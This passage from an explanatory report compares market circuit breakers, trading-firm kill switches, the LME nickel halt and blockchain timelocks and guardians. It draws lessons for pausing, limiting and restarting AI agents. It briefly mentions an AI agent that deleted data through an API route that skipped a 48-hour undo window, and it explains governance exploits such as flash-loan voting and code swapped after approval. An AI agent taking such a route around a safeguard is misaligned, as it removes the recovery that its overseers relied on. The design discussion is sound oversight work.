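The fund halts then added to the confusion, since a trader who had bought one fund could not be sure of selling it, or of using another to offset the risk. This explanation is incomplete. InvestmentNews reports that a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, although every Nasdaq share had opened on time, and about 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt. A general shortage of buyers also mattered. In the opening minutes, the number of fund shares that traders were offering to buy or sell near the current price was more than 90% below normal.

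The late openings also kept the market-wide halt from triggering. As in March 2020, the official S&P 500 index still included old prices for shares that had not opened in New York. The index was never down more than 5.2%, while the same shares at current prices were down 8%, past the 7% threshold for a halt.

Anyone who stops part of a system therefore needs to know beforehand what depends on that part. Suppose a shop uses one AI agent to update its stock records and another to take orders. If the operator pauses only the first, the second will keep selling goods that have run out. The operator could instead pause both, or have the program warn the second agent that the records are out of date and limit what it may sell. Such dependencies may not be obvious when several agents share a database or an email account.

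### Restarting

The 327 halted products averaged more than three halts each. Repeated halts often meant that trading had restarted at the wrong price. Suppose a fund worth $50 reopens at $40 because few buyers have returned. The system centres a new 10% band on $40, so the price can't rise above $44. When buyers return, they push it to $44 and trading pauses again. If it reopens at $44, the next limit is $48.40, so the safeguard pauses trading a third time before the price can recover to $50.

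The rules at the time made poor restarts more likely. If the exchange that listed a share had not reopened it within ten minutes, other exchanges could begin trading it without a price from a full auction, and with a band three times the normal width for the first 30 seconds.

The exchanges rewrote these rules together, and the changes took effect in November 2017. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), a pause lasts until the listing exchange has reopened the share, however long that takes, and nobody may trade it without a price band. If the auction produces a price outside a permitted range, the exchange extends the auction and widens the range, but only on the side with too many orders. The SEC endorsed this one-sided widening when it approved the matching exchange rules. The SEC (2017) also approved a requirement to publish the range and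 the number of extensions, so that traders can follow the reopening.

Nasdaq has since adopted a similar schedule for other kinds of halt, as PolicyRisk's *Nasdaq Adds Price Protections for Stock Trading Halts* describes. A share with a reference price of $50 may at first reopen only between $45 and $55. If the auction price stays outside that range, the range widens to $40–$60 after an extension, then to $30–$70, and keeps widening every five minutes. The price can still change a lot, but the change takes longer, which gives buyers who think the price is absurd time to step in.

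These rules allow longer pauses to improve reopenings. They also give one exchange sole control over when a share trades again, which would be dangerous if that exchange broke down. The SEC therefore lets the other exchanges resume trading after at least ten minutes if the listing exchange reports that a technical fault prevents it from reopening the share. The edge of the last band then becomes the new reference price. By 2019 the exchanges had reported that reopenings went smoothly, including during the volatile trading of February 2018, but there had not been another morning like August 24.

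Restarting an AI agent needs as much planning as pausing it. While an agent is stopped, requests pile up and its information goes out of date. If it then sends 200 delayed refunds in a minute, it may trip the limit that stopped it, or pay customers whom a person has already refunded by hand. The operator should clear out old requests, refresh the agent's information and have it work slowly at first. The monitor's baseline for normal behaviour also needs resetting. If that baseline comes from the hour when the agent was malfunctioning, the monitor will flag healthy behaviour and stop the agent again, just as price bands in August 2015 halted trading in funds whose prices were returning to a fair level.

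## Kill switches at trading firms and discretionary decisions by exchanges

A firm that stops its own trading program is in much the same position as an operator who stops an AI agent. The firm runs the program, holds its credentials and pays for its mistakes. Its emergency control, often called a kill switch, cancels or blocks the program's orders before anyone has worked out what went wrong. Exchanges have a harder task when no rule covers an emergency, because whoever stops the market may also have to decide which traders lose money as a result.

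### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in American shares. For 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, one of its programs bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

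The program was a router, which split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. The old code, called Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop when it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and used the same marker on orders to switch it on. A technician mistakenly copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

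When the market opened at 9:30 am, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after each customer had received their shares because it had no working counter. Power Peg turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades.

Knight had received a warning an hour and a half earlier. From 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

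Soon after the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, at an average of almost $2.5 million a second. A limit that could block orders would probably have stopped the router within seconds.

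Knight's staff then made the problem worse. They had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the bug while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and marked orders then triggered Power Peg on all eight. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible repair, but they tried it on a running system before they understood the fault. They could have disconnected the router without diagnosing anything. That would have interrupted service to customers, so staff need to know beforehand that they are allowed to do it.

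Even a prompt disconnection would not have made Knight safe, because the firm would still have held the positions its router had already built up.

### Limits before the order and a switch after it

American regulators already required better controls. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, and Knight had to comply with it well before the failure. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have systems that block orders if they would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, look wrong in price or size, or seem to be duplicates. This applies even when customers direct their own trading through the broker's connection. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

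Knight's reviews listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but nobody asked what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. The firm had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one desk traded on leftover test data, and it responded by fixing that particular fault. One trading group had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, but the router had none. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* concludes that brokers should have controls that halt a system when its own behaviour becomes abnormal.

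The SEC suggested one such control, which compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer wants *Q* shares, the router has already traded *F* of them and orders for another *W* are waiting at exchanges, it may send a new order for *n* shares only if

*F* + *W* + *n* ≤ *Q*.

This check doesn't need a model of suspicious behaviour or a tuned threshold. An operator could use the same kind of check where an agent's task has a natural total. For example, if a person has approved refunds for 40 customers, the program can refuse a 41st, whatever reason the agent gives.

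European rules also require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to withdraw orders they have already sent. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, a firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where relevant, clients. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which person or desk is responsible for each order, since otherwise it could not stop one program without stopping the rest.

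The trading firm holds the kill switch. Under the European Commission's rules, its compliance staff must have direct access to the switch or be in contact with the people who do. This gives someone outside the trading desk a way to stop a program that the desk would prefer to keep running. The European markets regulator, ESMA (2017), says a firm need not connect all its systems to a single button, as long as it can cancel the orders.

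The FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), the British version of these rules, requires firms to set out how they will develop and test an algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it. RTS 6 also requires firms to check every year that their systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can cope with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Knight's monitoring screen, which lagged under heavy trading, might well have failed such a test.

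Cancelling unexecuted orders alone would have done little for Knight, because its router kept sending new orders that quickly became trades. A complete stop also has to block new orders. For an AI agent, this means clearing the queue of waiting actions and revoking the agent's ability to add to it.

### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

Ten years after Knight's failure, Citigroup had many of the controls that Knight lacked but still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. A trader in its London business meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but instead entered 58 million units of a share index. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket was worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British regulator that supervises large banks and investment firms, explains how the order got through.

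The trader checked the total, but a price feed was unavailable and the system had substituted a price of −1, so it displayed a value of minus 58 million and the trader saw the expected figure. A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 were "hard" blocks that a trader could not override. The rest were "soft" blocks, which the trader overrode without reading them.

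The hard blocks and other controls stopped $255 billion of the order and let $189 billion through to a trading algorithm, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA and PRA fine £60m for failures in trading systems and controls* (2024), although the Prudential Regulation Authority puts the second figure at $196 billion. Controls inside the algorithm then suspended orders worth another $163 billion. The sales that got through were about 0.3% of the mistaken basket but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Several European share indices moved sharply during the sales.

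A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the order at the start. Citigroup's New York desk had used one for about nine years, but the London desk had only a soft limit of $100 million. That limit also depended on the missing price. Without it, the system could not calculate the total, and it only showed a message saying so, near the bottom of the 711 warnings, that the trader could dismiss. A safeguard should block an action when it cannot calculate the value it is meant to check.

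Human monitoring failed as well. One team was away, and the colleague covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. A second team's system filtered out most of the relevant alerts, and the team did not email a warning until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had found the mistake by chance while checking a junior colleague's work, and needed several attempts to cancel the order. The episode lasted about 15 minutes. The two British regulators fined the firm more than £60 million.

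The warnings were easy to dismiss, like the approval prompts of coding agents, and adding more would have made them less effective. An operator who wants an agent's spending limit to hold should prevent the person running the task from overriding it alone, and apply it to the whole task as well as to each step.

### The nickel market, March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) stopped its nickel market on March 8, 2022, without a preset rule for when to do so, and then cancelled all of that day's trades. The price had begun to climb after Russia, a large nickel producer, invaded Ukraine. Many traders had short positions, meaning they had agreed to sell nickel later at a fixed price and would lose money if the market price rose. As their losses grew, they had to deposit more cash, called margin, as security. Those who could not pay, or wanted to limit their losses, had to buy nickel to close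 their positions, which pushed the price up further.

| London time | Price per tonne | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 7, 1:00 am | just under $30,000 | The electronic market opens |
| March 7, 6:59 pm | $50,300 | The electronic market closes |
| March 8, 4:49 am | $60,000 | Night staff switch off the price bands |
| March 8, 6:08 am | $101,365 | The price peaks |
| March 8, 8:15 am | above $80,000 | The LME suspends trading |
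| March 8, 12:05 pm | no trading | The LME cancels all trades since midnight |

The exchange had two automatic price bands. The inner band limited the gap between consecutive trades, and the wider outer band limited how far the price could move within a set period. The *Final Notice* (2025) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, found that the staff who ran the bands saw them as a guard against typing errors and faulty programs. When genuine trades hit a band, staff therefore saw the band as the problem. On March 7 they widened the outer band from $2,350 to $6,000.

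From 1:00 to 7:30 am, only a team in Hong Kong, usually two people, watched the electronic market. Managers in London had spent the previous afternoon discussing whether to cap the price or suspend trading, but nobody told the night team. Its handover note said that the price bands might need suspending again. As the price rose, the team emailed London mailboxes that nobody monitored overnight. It had managers' emergency phone numbers but had not been trained to treat a rapid price rise as a reason to call. At 4:49 am, as traders complained that the system was rejecting their orders, the team switched the bands off.

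The outer band had limited price moves to $6,000 an hour. At that rate the price could have risen by about $8,000 in the next 79 minutes, but it rose by more than $41,000. The FCA concluded that switching off the bands allowed the price to rise much faster. The LME pointed out, in a reply quoted in Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025), that the FCA did not find that the bands would have prevented the crisis. The largest cause was traders' very large short positions outside the exchange, which the LME could not see.

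The FCA fined the LME £9,245,900 in March 2025, its first fine against a British exchange. Senior managers did not know that the price bands were off when they made their decisions on March 8, 2022. They found out around March 9, but the LME did not tell the FCA until May 19, even though the FCA had asked about the bands in April. The LME also lacked a reliable record of how staff had changed the settings. The FCA did not accuse the LME of deliberately hiding anything.

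The night team could loosen the limits but not halt the market, and the managers who could halt it were asleep. This is backwards for any system that runs overnight. The person on duty should be able to pause an AI agent without asking anyone, but should need a second person's approval to remove its limits.

### Suspending trades and cancelling them

The LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, woke at about 5:30 am and had decided by 5:50 that the market was disorderly, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2024). Trading continued for almost another two and a half hours while managers conferred and drafted a notice.

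The suspension did not settle what would happen to the trades already made that morning. The exchange's clearing house, LME Clear, guarantees every trade and would have had to cover the losses if a member could not pay. If the trades had stood and LME Clear had used their prices to calculate margin, members would have owed $19.75 billion within hours. Managers expected at least five members to default and thought at least four others were at risk. LME Clear would then have had to buy nickel to close the defaulters' positions, which could have driven the price up again.

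Managers decided at a 52-minute meeting to cancel the trades. They also considered changing the trades' prices, or letting the trades stand while calculating margin from the previous day's price. The High Court's *Elliott Associates v The London Metal Exchange* (2023) valued the cancelled trades at about $12 billion, while the FCA gives $13.373 billion.

The hedge fund Elliott Associates said the decision cost it $456 million in profits, and the trading firm Jane Street claimed a loss of about $15 million. Both sued and lost in the High Court in 2023. Elliott appealed, arguing that the LME had no power to cancel the trades, had given it no chance to object and had acted for an improper purpose. It also complained that Chamberlain had not investigated the cause of the price rise or realised that the price bands were off.

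Elliott's appeal failed in October 2024. The judges held that the law required the exchange to have the power to cancel trades in response to sudden, extreme price movements, according to City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* (2024). Elliott did establish that its agreed trades counted as property under human rights law. But Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains that this did not help, because the trades had always been subject to the exchange's power to cancel them.

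### The case for and against discretion

The best argument for discretion is that nobody had written a rule for this situation. The one-day rise on March 7 was nearly five times the next largest in 20 years. Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* reports that a judge in the appeal called the following morning "a once in a generation event". A price limit could have halted trading, but people still had to weigh a wave of defaults against the unfairness of cancelling trades. The Court of Appeal also accepted that the decision was urgent. Other metals were still trading, so members close to default could have taken on more risk while the LME consulted them.

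However, discretion also allowed managers to wait. They had considered a price limit on March 7 and rejected it, partly for fear of unintended consequences and partly because they expected the price to fall. A fixed limit would have applied regardless of their expectations. Shanghai's exchange had a fixed limit, which automatically suspended its nickel trading on both days.

The more serious objection is that the LME had an interest in the outcome. It and LME Clear are profit-making companies with the same owner, and LME Clear guaranteed the trades. Cancelling them protected the clearing house, its members and traders with short positions, at the expense of those who had sold at high prices. This doesn't prove favouritism, since mass defaults could have hurt almost everyone in the market, and Elliott did not allege bad faith. But the traders who lost out had to trust an exchange that benefited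 from its own decision, and the law largely protects exchanges from paying damages for regulatory decisions. Users of blockchain systems face a similar problem when a few keyholders can freeze or move their money.

Cancelling trades is much harder to justify than suspending trading. A suspension applies to everyone from that moment on, whereas a cancellation takes completed deals away from particular people. *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (Tobin and Desai, 2023) quotes Jane Street's view that traders should have confidence that "trades entered in good faith are respected". Without that confidence, fewer traders may be willing to sell during the next squeeze, when the market most needs sellers.

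Operators of AI agents can face the same difficulty. If a shop's agent sells 300 laptops at a tenth of their price, pausing the agent affects only future customers, but cancelling the orders takes something from people who may have bought in good faith. The shop will have a stronger case for cancelling if it had already stated in its terms when it could do so.

The LME moved towards fixed rules after the crisis. When nickel trading resumed on March 16, 2022, the exchange limited daily price moves to 15%, and it did not restore night trading in nickel until a year later.

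## Timelocks, or delays before a change takes effect

Many blockchain projects put approved changes in a timelock, which gives users notice before the changes take effect but also delays urgent repairs. The London Metal Exchange, by contrast, cancelled nickel traders' deals without giving them notice.

### From proposal to execution

Someone proposes a change by publishing the exact commands to be run, such as an instruction to replace one lending program with another. Token holders or keyholders approve it. The timelock then queues the commands with the earliest time they may run. When that time comes, someone executes the change, unless a person with the power to cancel it has already done so.

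The project's other programs accept such commands only from the timelock, so even the people who approved a change cannot skip the wait. This protects against stolen keys, which accounted for 43.8% of the money hackers took in 2024, according to figures quoted in Trail of Bits' *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk*. Without a timelock, a thief who obtains enough signatures on a multisig can empty the system at once.

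A vote is often a weak check on its own. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) covers 54 organisations that make decisions by token vote. Token holders can assign their votes to a delegate, and in 24 of the 38 organisations with usable data, the largest delegate alone had enough votes to meet the minimum turnout. In the typical organisation, holders voted with only about 4% of all tokens on recent proposals. Many people with money at stake may therefore first hear of a change while it is in the timelock queue.

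### Vetoing a change or leaving before it

People can use the delay to veto the change or to leave. A veto protects everyone, including users who never heard of the change, but someone must have the power to cancel the change. Users can leave without anyone's agreement, but leaving protects only those who get out in time.

In both cases the delay *D* has to be longer than the response:

*D* > time to notice + time to decide + time to act.

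Suppose a malicious change enters a 24-hour timelock on a Friday evening. A volunteer notices it after 10 hours, experts need another 6 hours to agree that it is dangerous, and collecting three keyholders' signatures takes 12 more. The response takes 28 hours, so the change takes effect four hours before it can be cancelled. If one keyholder could cancel the change within an hour, the response would take 17 hours and stop the change in time.

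Users who want to leave before a change takes effect need enough time to complete a withdrawal. At Lido, described below, withdrawals can take weeks or months when many people leave at once, so a delay of a few days would not be long enough for all of them. A lending system may also be unable to repay everyone at short notice because it has lent the money to others.

### What the wait costs

If a fault is already losing money and its repair has to go through a timelock, the cost of waiting is roughly

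damage per day × days until the repair takes effect.

A fault that loses $5 million a day costs $35 million if the repair takes a week and $10 million if it takes two days.

This gives a rough way to choose the length of a delay. Suppose a project expects one hostile proposal in ten years, with $100 million at stake, and one serious fault every two years, which loses $1 million a day until it is fixed. Each extra day of delay slows the fix and so costs an average of $500,000 a year. Each percentage point added to the chance of stopping the hostile proposal saves an average of $100,000 a year, so an extra day is worthwhile only if it adds more than five points. A second day might well do that, but a fifteenth almost certainly would not.

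### Compound, 2021

In 2021, Compound, a lending system that rewards users with its own token, COMP, had to wait for a repair to a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they were due. The bug was in Proposal 62, which changed how Compound calculated rewards. The proposal passed by 729,781 votes to none, and nobody stopped it during the usual review and delay before it took effect on September 29.

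Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, wrote that there were "no admin controls or community tools to disable the COMP distribution", as NewsBTC reported. Any repair had to go through the same seven-day process. According to the news site Blockworks, Compound had adopted it to keep anyone from rushing malicious code through.

Within hours, a community member proposed switching off the rewards until someone could write a proper fix. The proposal passed, but the member cancelled it on October 6 because it would have broken other companies' programs that relied on claiming COMP. A narrower fix took effect on October 8, nine days after the fault appeared.

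At first, about 280,000 COMP were at risk. During the wait, a transaction moved another 202,472 COMP, then worth $68 million, from a reserve into the faulty contract, according to Forkast's *Bug bites DeFi protocol Compound again*. That single transaction increased the amount at risk by more than 70%, so the damage did not build up at a steady daily rate. Compound (2021) reported in mid-October that users had returned 163,000 wrongly claimed COMP and still held about 200,000.

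Tally, which runs a voting platform for such projects, asked afterwards whether timelocks were worth the risk. A shorter delay would have limited this loss but given users less time to respond to a malicious proposal. A separate switch for suspending rewards immediately would have avoided that trade-off. The cancelled proposal suggests that Compound would also have needed to test the switch in advance to find out which other programs it would break.

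### Compounder Finance, 2020

Compounder Finance invested its customers' deposits through programs called strategies. After an auditor reviewed the original strategies, the team wrote seven new ones without the checks on who could withdraw customers' money. It put them through a 24-hour timelock, installed them and took about $12.5 million, according to Rekt's *Compounder Finance*.

The commands were public for the whole 24 hours. The auditor, Solidity Finance, told CoinGeek that its report had linked to the timelock "so users would know where to watch". According to CoinDesk, it had also spoken to the developers in mid-November about the team's power to swap strategies, but the developers themselves later misused that power. Solidity Finance later called the timelock "clearly unmonitored".

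A veto was probably never possible, because the team itself ran the timelock. Customers could only withdraw their money, and to know they should, they would have had to notice that a new program was missing a few lines. Rekt considered the 24-hour delay too short and recommended automatic alerts. The alerts would probably have helped more than a longer delay, since nobody seems to have been looking. Without understanding the code, customers could have withdrawn their money whenever an alert told them a strategy had changed, then returned once an expert had checked the change.

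### Tornado Cash, 2023

In May 2023, Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, executed code that its voters had not approved. An attacker had submitted a proposal that looked harmless, and token holders passed it. Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* explains that after the vote, the attacker replaced a second piece of code that the proposal relied on. The new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes and control of the system.

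This trick works because a proposal often gives a program's address rather than the program itself. Code on a blockchain usually can't change, so voters assume the program they inspected is the one that will run. But a program can call another that its author can replace. OpenZeppelin (2023), a security firm, also points to "metamorphic" contracts, whose code can change while the address stays the same.

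The firm estimated that $275 million had been at risk and that the attacker stole about $750,000. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports that the attacker stole 483,000 of the project's tokens and exchanged most of them for about $890,000 in ether, Ethereum's currency. The attacker then proposed giving control back, and the proposal passed on May 26 with 517,000 votes in favour and none against. The attacker had more than twice that many votes and could have kept control.

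A timelock could prevent such a swap by recording a fingerprint of the code at the time of approval. The fingerprint is a short number computed from the code, and in practice it changes if the code does. The timelock would compute it again just before execution and block the proposal if the two numbers differed. It would have to do this for every program the proposal calls. Someone who approves an AI agent's request to run a script needs the same check, because the agent or another program could change the file after the person has read it.

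Fingerprints don't help if the code stays the same but voters misunderstand it. The co-founder of the auditing firm CertiK told Fortune (2023) that outside audits of proposals would help prevent such takeovers, but that auditing every one would be expensive and slow voting.

### Beanstalk, 2022

Beanstalk issued the Bean, a digital coin meant to stay worth one dollar. An emergency route let a two-thirds majority make a change 24 hours after someone proposed it. The usual wait was seven days, according to LancerShield's *Beanstalk Flash Loan Governance Exploit*.

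In April 2022 an attacker deposited about 212,000 Beans in Beanstalk, enough to earn the right to make proposals, and submitted two, one of them malicious. Just over 24 hours later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, a loan taken out and repaid within a single transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction is void, so the lender needs no collateral. The attacker deposited the borrowed money in Beanstalk and received more than two-thirds of the votes. In the same transaction, the attacker approved the malicious proposal, drained the system and repaid the loan.

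Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* puts Beanstalk's loss at about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $80 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the stolen assets at about $77 million, excluding Beans. Fortune (2022) reported that the Bean fell to about 6.5 cents within two days.

Beanstalk's founders saw the proposals before the theft, although Trail of Bits blames an unmonitored timelock. In a public call that Beanstalk recorded, they said these were the first on-chain proposals the development team had not known about beforehand. "We looked at it and it seemed a little bit weird," one of them said. One proposal appeared to donate 250,000 Beans to Ukraine, and they took the other for a duplicate. The founders also had keys that could pause the system, but they failed to recognise the danger and used the keys only after the theft.

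Beanstalk's emergency route also put the delay in the wrong place. An ordinary timelock starts after approval, so everyone can see that a change has passed before it takes effect. Beanstalk's 24-hour delay ran before approval, when a watcher would have seen a strange proposal without the majority it needed. The votes then arrived and the proposal took effect in the same transaction, which left no time to respond. A further delay after the vote would have exposed the hostile majority. The founders concluded that the voting system needed protection against flash loans. One way to provide it is to count only votes that people held before the proposal appeared.

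An attacker can choose the fastest route to a given result, so a system's real delay is the delay on that route. Beanstalk's seven-day wait gave no protection against someone who could use the 24-hour route. Railway's 48-hour window for undoing deletions likewise did not protect PocketOS, because the agent used the API, where the window did not apply.

### Lido's delay grows with the objections

Lido tries to combine a short wait for ordinary changes with a long one for disputed changes. People give Lido ether to stake, which means locking it up to help run the Ethereum blockchain in return for a reward. They receive a token, stETH, that represents their deposit. Holders of a different token, LDO, decide on changes to the system, so the people deciding may not be the ones whose money is at risk. Blockworks' *Lido gears up for Dual Governance* reports that LDO holders voted in June 2025 on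 a plan to let stETH holders delay those decisions.

An approved change normally waits three days, according to Lido's *Dual Governance*. Anyone who objects can lock their stETH in a special contract. Once the contract holds 1% of all stETH, the wait becomes at least five days, and it grows in proportion to the objections until it reaches 45 days at 10%. If *s* is the percentage of stETH locked in protest, the wait in days is roughly

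5 + 40 × (*s* − 1) / 9, for *s* between 1 and 10.

When objectors have locked 5.5%, for example, the delay is 25 days. If they still have more than 10% locked after the 45 days, LDO holders can't change anything until the objectors have withdrawn their money. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* calls this last stage a "rage quit".

The system therefore gives LDO holders time to see the opposition growing and cancel the change. If they don't, the objectors can leave before it takes effect. Runtime Verification, a firm that reviewed the design, proved a limit on how long objections can block changes without leading to a rage quit. With Lido's settings, the limit is about 48 days.

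Lido asked two outside teams to test the settings, one using game theory and the other simulating how stETH holders behave. The simulations supported a threshold of between 0.75% and 1.5% for starting the longer delay. A lower threshold would let many more holders block decisions for their own ends, and objectors would often fail to reach a higher one in time. These results depend on assumptions about how fast holders respond, since many keep their stETH with an exchange or in another program and can't lock it immediately.

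The game theorists found that the mechanism worked mostly as intended against obviously malicious proposals, but they were less sure about proposals with unclear effects. The mechanism could also fail if cautious users withdrew early, because that would leave less stETH to trigger the longer delay. A hostile group might also hold up decisions by repeatedly starting and stopping its objections. However, starting a delay would take a lot of money. Lido held about $33 billion when Runtime Verification reviewed the design, and 1% of that is $330 million.

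Lido also created two ways around the delay. During the first year, an emergency committee could suspend the mechanism and temporarily return full control to LDO holders. A second committee, made up of three groups of outsiders, can force a change through after a long deadlock if at least two of the groups agree. These powers are useful if the mechanism breaks down, but they also give attackers a reason to target the committee members.

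### Longer waits for larger sums

Wormhole, a bridge for moving money between blockchains, delays transfers according to their size. Its Governor limits the dollar value of tokens that can leave a blockchain in 24 hours. Transfers that would exceed the limit wait until there is room, for at most 24 hours (Wormhole, 2024). A transfer above a certain size always waits 24 hours before Wormhole's validators sign it (Wormhole, *Modify Governor whitepaper to include information about Flow Cancelling*).

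Suppose the limit is $10 million and a thief requests $50 million in small transfers. The first $10 million leaves at once, and the Governor delays the other $40 million for a day. The thief gets that money too unless the validators notice the theft within the day and refuse to sign the remaining transfers.

Most users never notice a limit like this unless someone else has used it up. Wormhole's *Governor* says the design does not aim to stop one person from deliberately filling the limit and delaying everyone else. By June 2024, ordinary use often brought several blockchains close to their limits. Wormhole responded by letting incoming transfers of certain tokens offset outgoing ones, so that the limit applied to the net outflow. An AI agent's daily spending limit could work similarly, with small purchases going through at once and larger ones waiting for a check.

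### Paying people to find fraud

The Rainbow Bridge, which connects Ethereum to a blockchain called NEAR, rewards people who spot false information during a waiting period. The bridge relies on records of what happened on NEAR to release money on Ethereum. Anyone can submit a NEAR block, which is a batch of recorded transactions, along with a deposit. The bridge accepts the block provisionally, but if someone proves it false during the waiting period, the bridge discards it and the sender loses the deposit.

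On Saturday, August 20, 2022, an attacker submitted a forged block to the Rainbow Bridge with a deposit of 5 ether. Automated watchers challenged it 31 seconds later, and the attacker lost the deposit, according to CryptoSlate. Alex Shevchenko, the head of Aurora Labs, suggested in *on the Rainbow Bridge attack during the weekend* (2022) that the attacker had chosen a weekend hoping staff would be slow to respond. Staff checked the bridge within the hour, but the watchers had already stopped the attack.

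The reward can attract people with no other connection to the bridge. DappRadar reports that in an earlier attack, in May 2022, one of the bridge's own watchers spotted the forged block, but an independent trading bot challenged it and won the 2.5-ether deposit. The bot's challenge helped the bridge, although official watchers may lose interest if bots regularly take their reward.

The deposit does little to deter attacks. If a forged block could steal $10 million and the deposit were worth $10,000, an attack would be profitable on average if its chance of going unnoticed were more than about one in a thousand. The bridge's safety therefore depends on several reliable watchers that are unlikely to fail together.

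The watchers were fast because they only had to compare the submitted block with the real NEAR blockchain. Beanstalk's founders had the harder task of working out what an unfamiliar program would do. Paid challengers would suit AI agents best where a program can check the agent's work, for example by comparing an invoice with the order it refers to. They would be less useful for judging whether an agent's email was misleading.

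### What a timelock needs in order to work

A timelock is useful only if someone watches the queue, can understand the changes in it and has the power to cancel them, and if there is no easier way around it. Watching is the easiest of these tasks to automate. Trail of Bits recommends software that compares every queued command with the changes the team expects and raises an alarm if one doesn't match. The team can then cancel first and investigate afterwards. Beanstalk's founders, for example, could have acted simply because nobody they knew had made the proposals. A mistaken cancellation usually does little harm, because the proposer can submit the change again.

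The description of a change also has to be readable. If the queue shows only an address and a string of code, most users can't tell what the change will do. A summary such as "this lets the team withdraw all deposits" would be much more useful, but software should generate it from the code, because a proposer can write a misleading one.

The power to cancel should belong to someone other than the people who make the changes. Trail of Bits suggests giving it to the security team, with a single key or only a few required signatures. A thief who stole that key couldn't take any money but could keep cancelling changes, including the vote to replace the key, so the project needs a way to replace it that its holder can't block.

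Ways around a timelock are hard to close off because there may be many of them, and a flaw in the timelock's own software can be one. OpenZeppelin's *TimelockController Vulnerability Post-mortem* describes a critical flaw in a timelock that the firm had published for any project to use, although the firm found no critical case in which money was at risk. Keyholders can also remove the delay, as they did at the trading platform Drift. A change that shortens or removes a timelock should therefore have to wait at least as long as the changes it would speed up.

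## Guardians, or small groups with the power to pause

A guardian can stop a process immediately, which Compound had no way to do with its faulty rewards in 2021. Because a guardian could misuse this power, projects often let it do little more than pause.

### Few to pause, more to resume

Many projects let a few keyholders pause the system but require more of them, or a full vote, to restart it or change anything. A mistaken pause usually delays users, while a malicious code change can cost them all their money. Restarting before anyone has fixed the fault lets a theft continue.

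Centrifuge runs investment pools on several blockchains. According to its *Guardian*, the emergency team can respond instantly, but a full restart needs agreement among the multisig's signers, and new permissions wait 48 hours in a timelock. The pause stops messages between blockchains, but customers can still deposit and withdraw on each one. A separate team handles daily operations and can't pause anything.

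More powerful actions tend to require more signatures. Proof of Talk, a conference organiser, lists several thresholds as of September 2026. Three of six committee members together can pause parts of Lido. At the lending system Aave, four of seven guardians together can use emergency powers over the markets, and five of nine can veto an approved change. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, requires nine of twelve council members to approve an emergency action, which can include replacing its software without delay.

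Engineers disagree about whether one signature should be enough to pause a system. In a forum discussion, *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, one participant argued for two, because an attacker could time a pause "to severely harm a specific party". For example, if someone pauses a lending system while prices are falling, borrowers can't add collateral to protect their loans, and the attacker can prepare to buy what they lose when the system restarts. Another participant preferred to let any one member pause and any two resume, so that the others could undo a rogue pause.

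### The arithmetic of a multisig

Suppose a multisig has *n* keyholders and something happens to each of them independently with probability *q*. The chance that it happens to at least *m* of them is

the sum, for *k* from *m* to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. The same formula gives the chance that an attacker captures enough keys and the chance that enough honest signers respond in time.

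If five keys each have an independent 5% chance of capture, an attacker has a 77.4% chance of getting none, a 20.4% chance of getting exactly one, and a 2.3% chance of getting two or more. In this example, each signer also has a 70% chance of being reachable within ten minutes.

| Signatures required | Attacker captures enough keys | Enough signers respond in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
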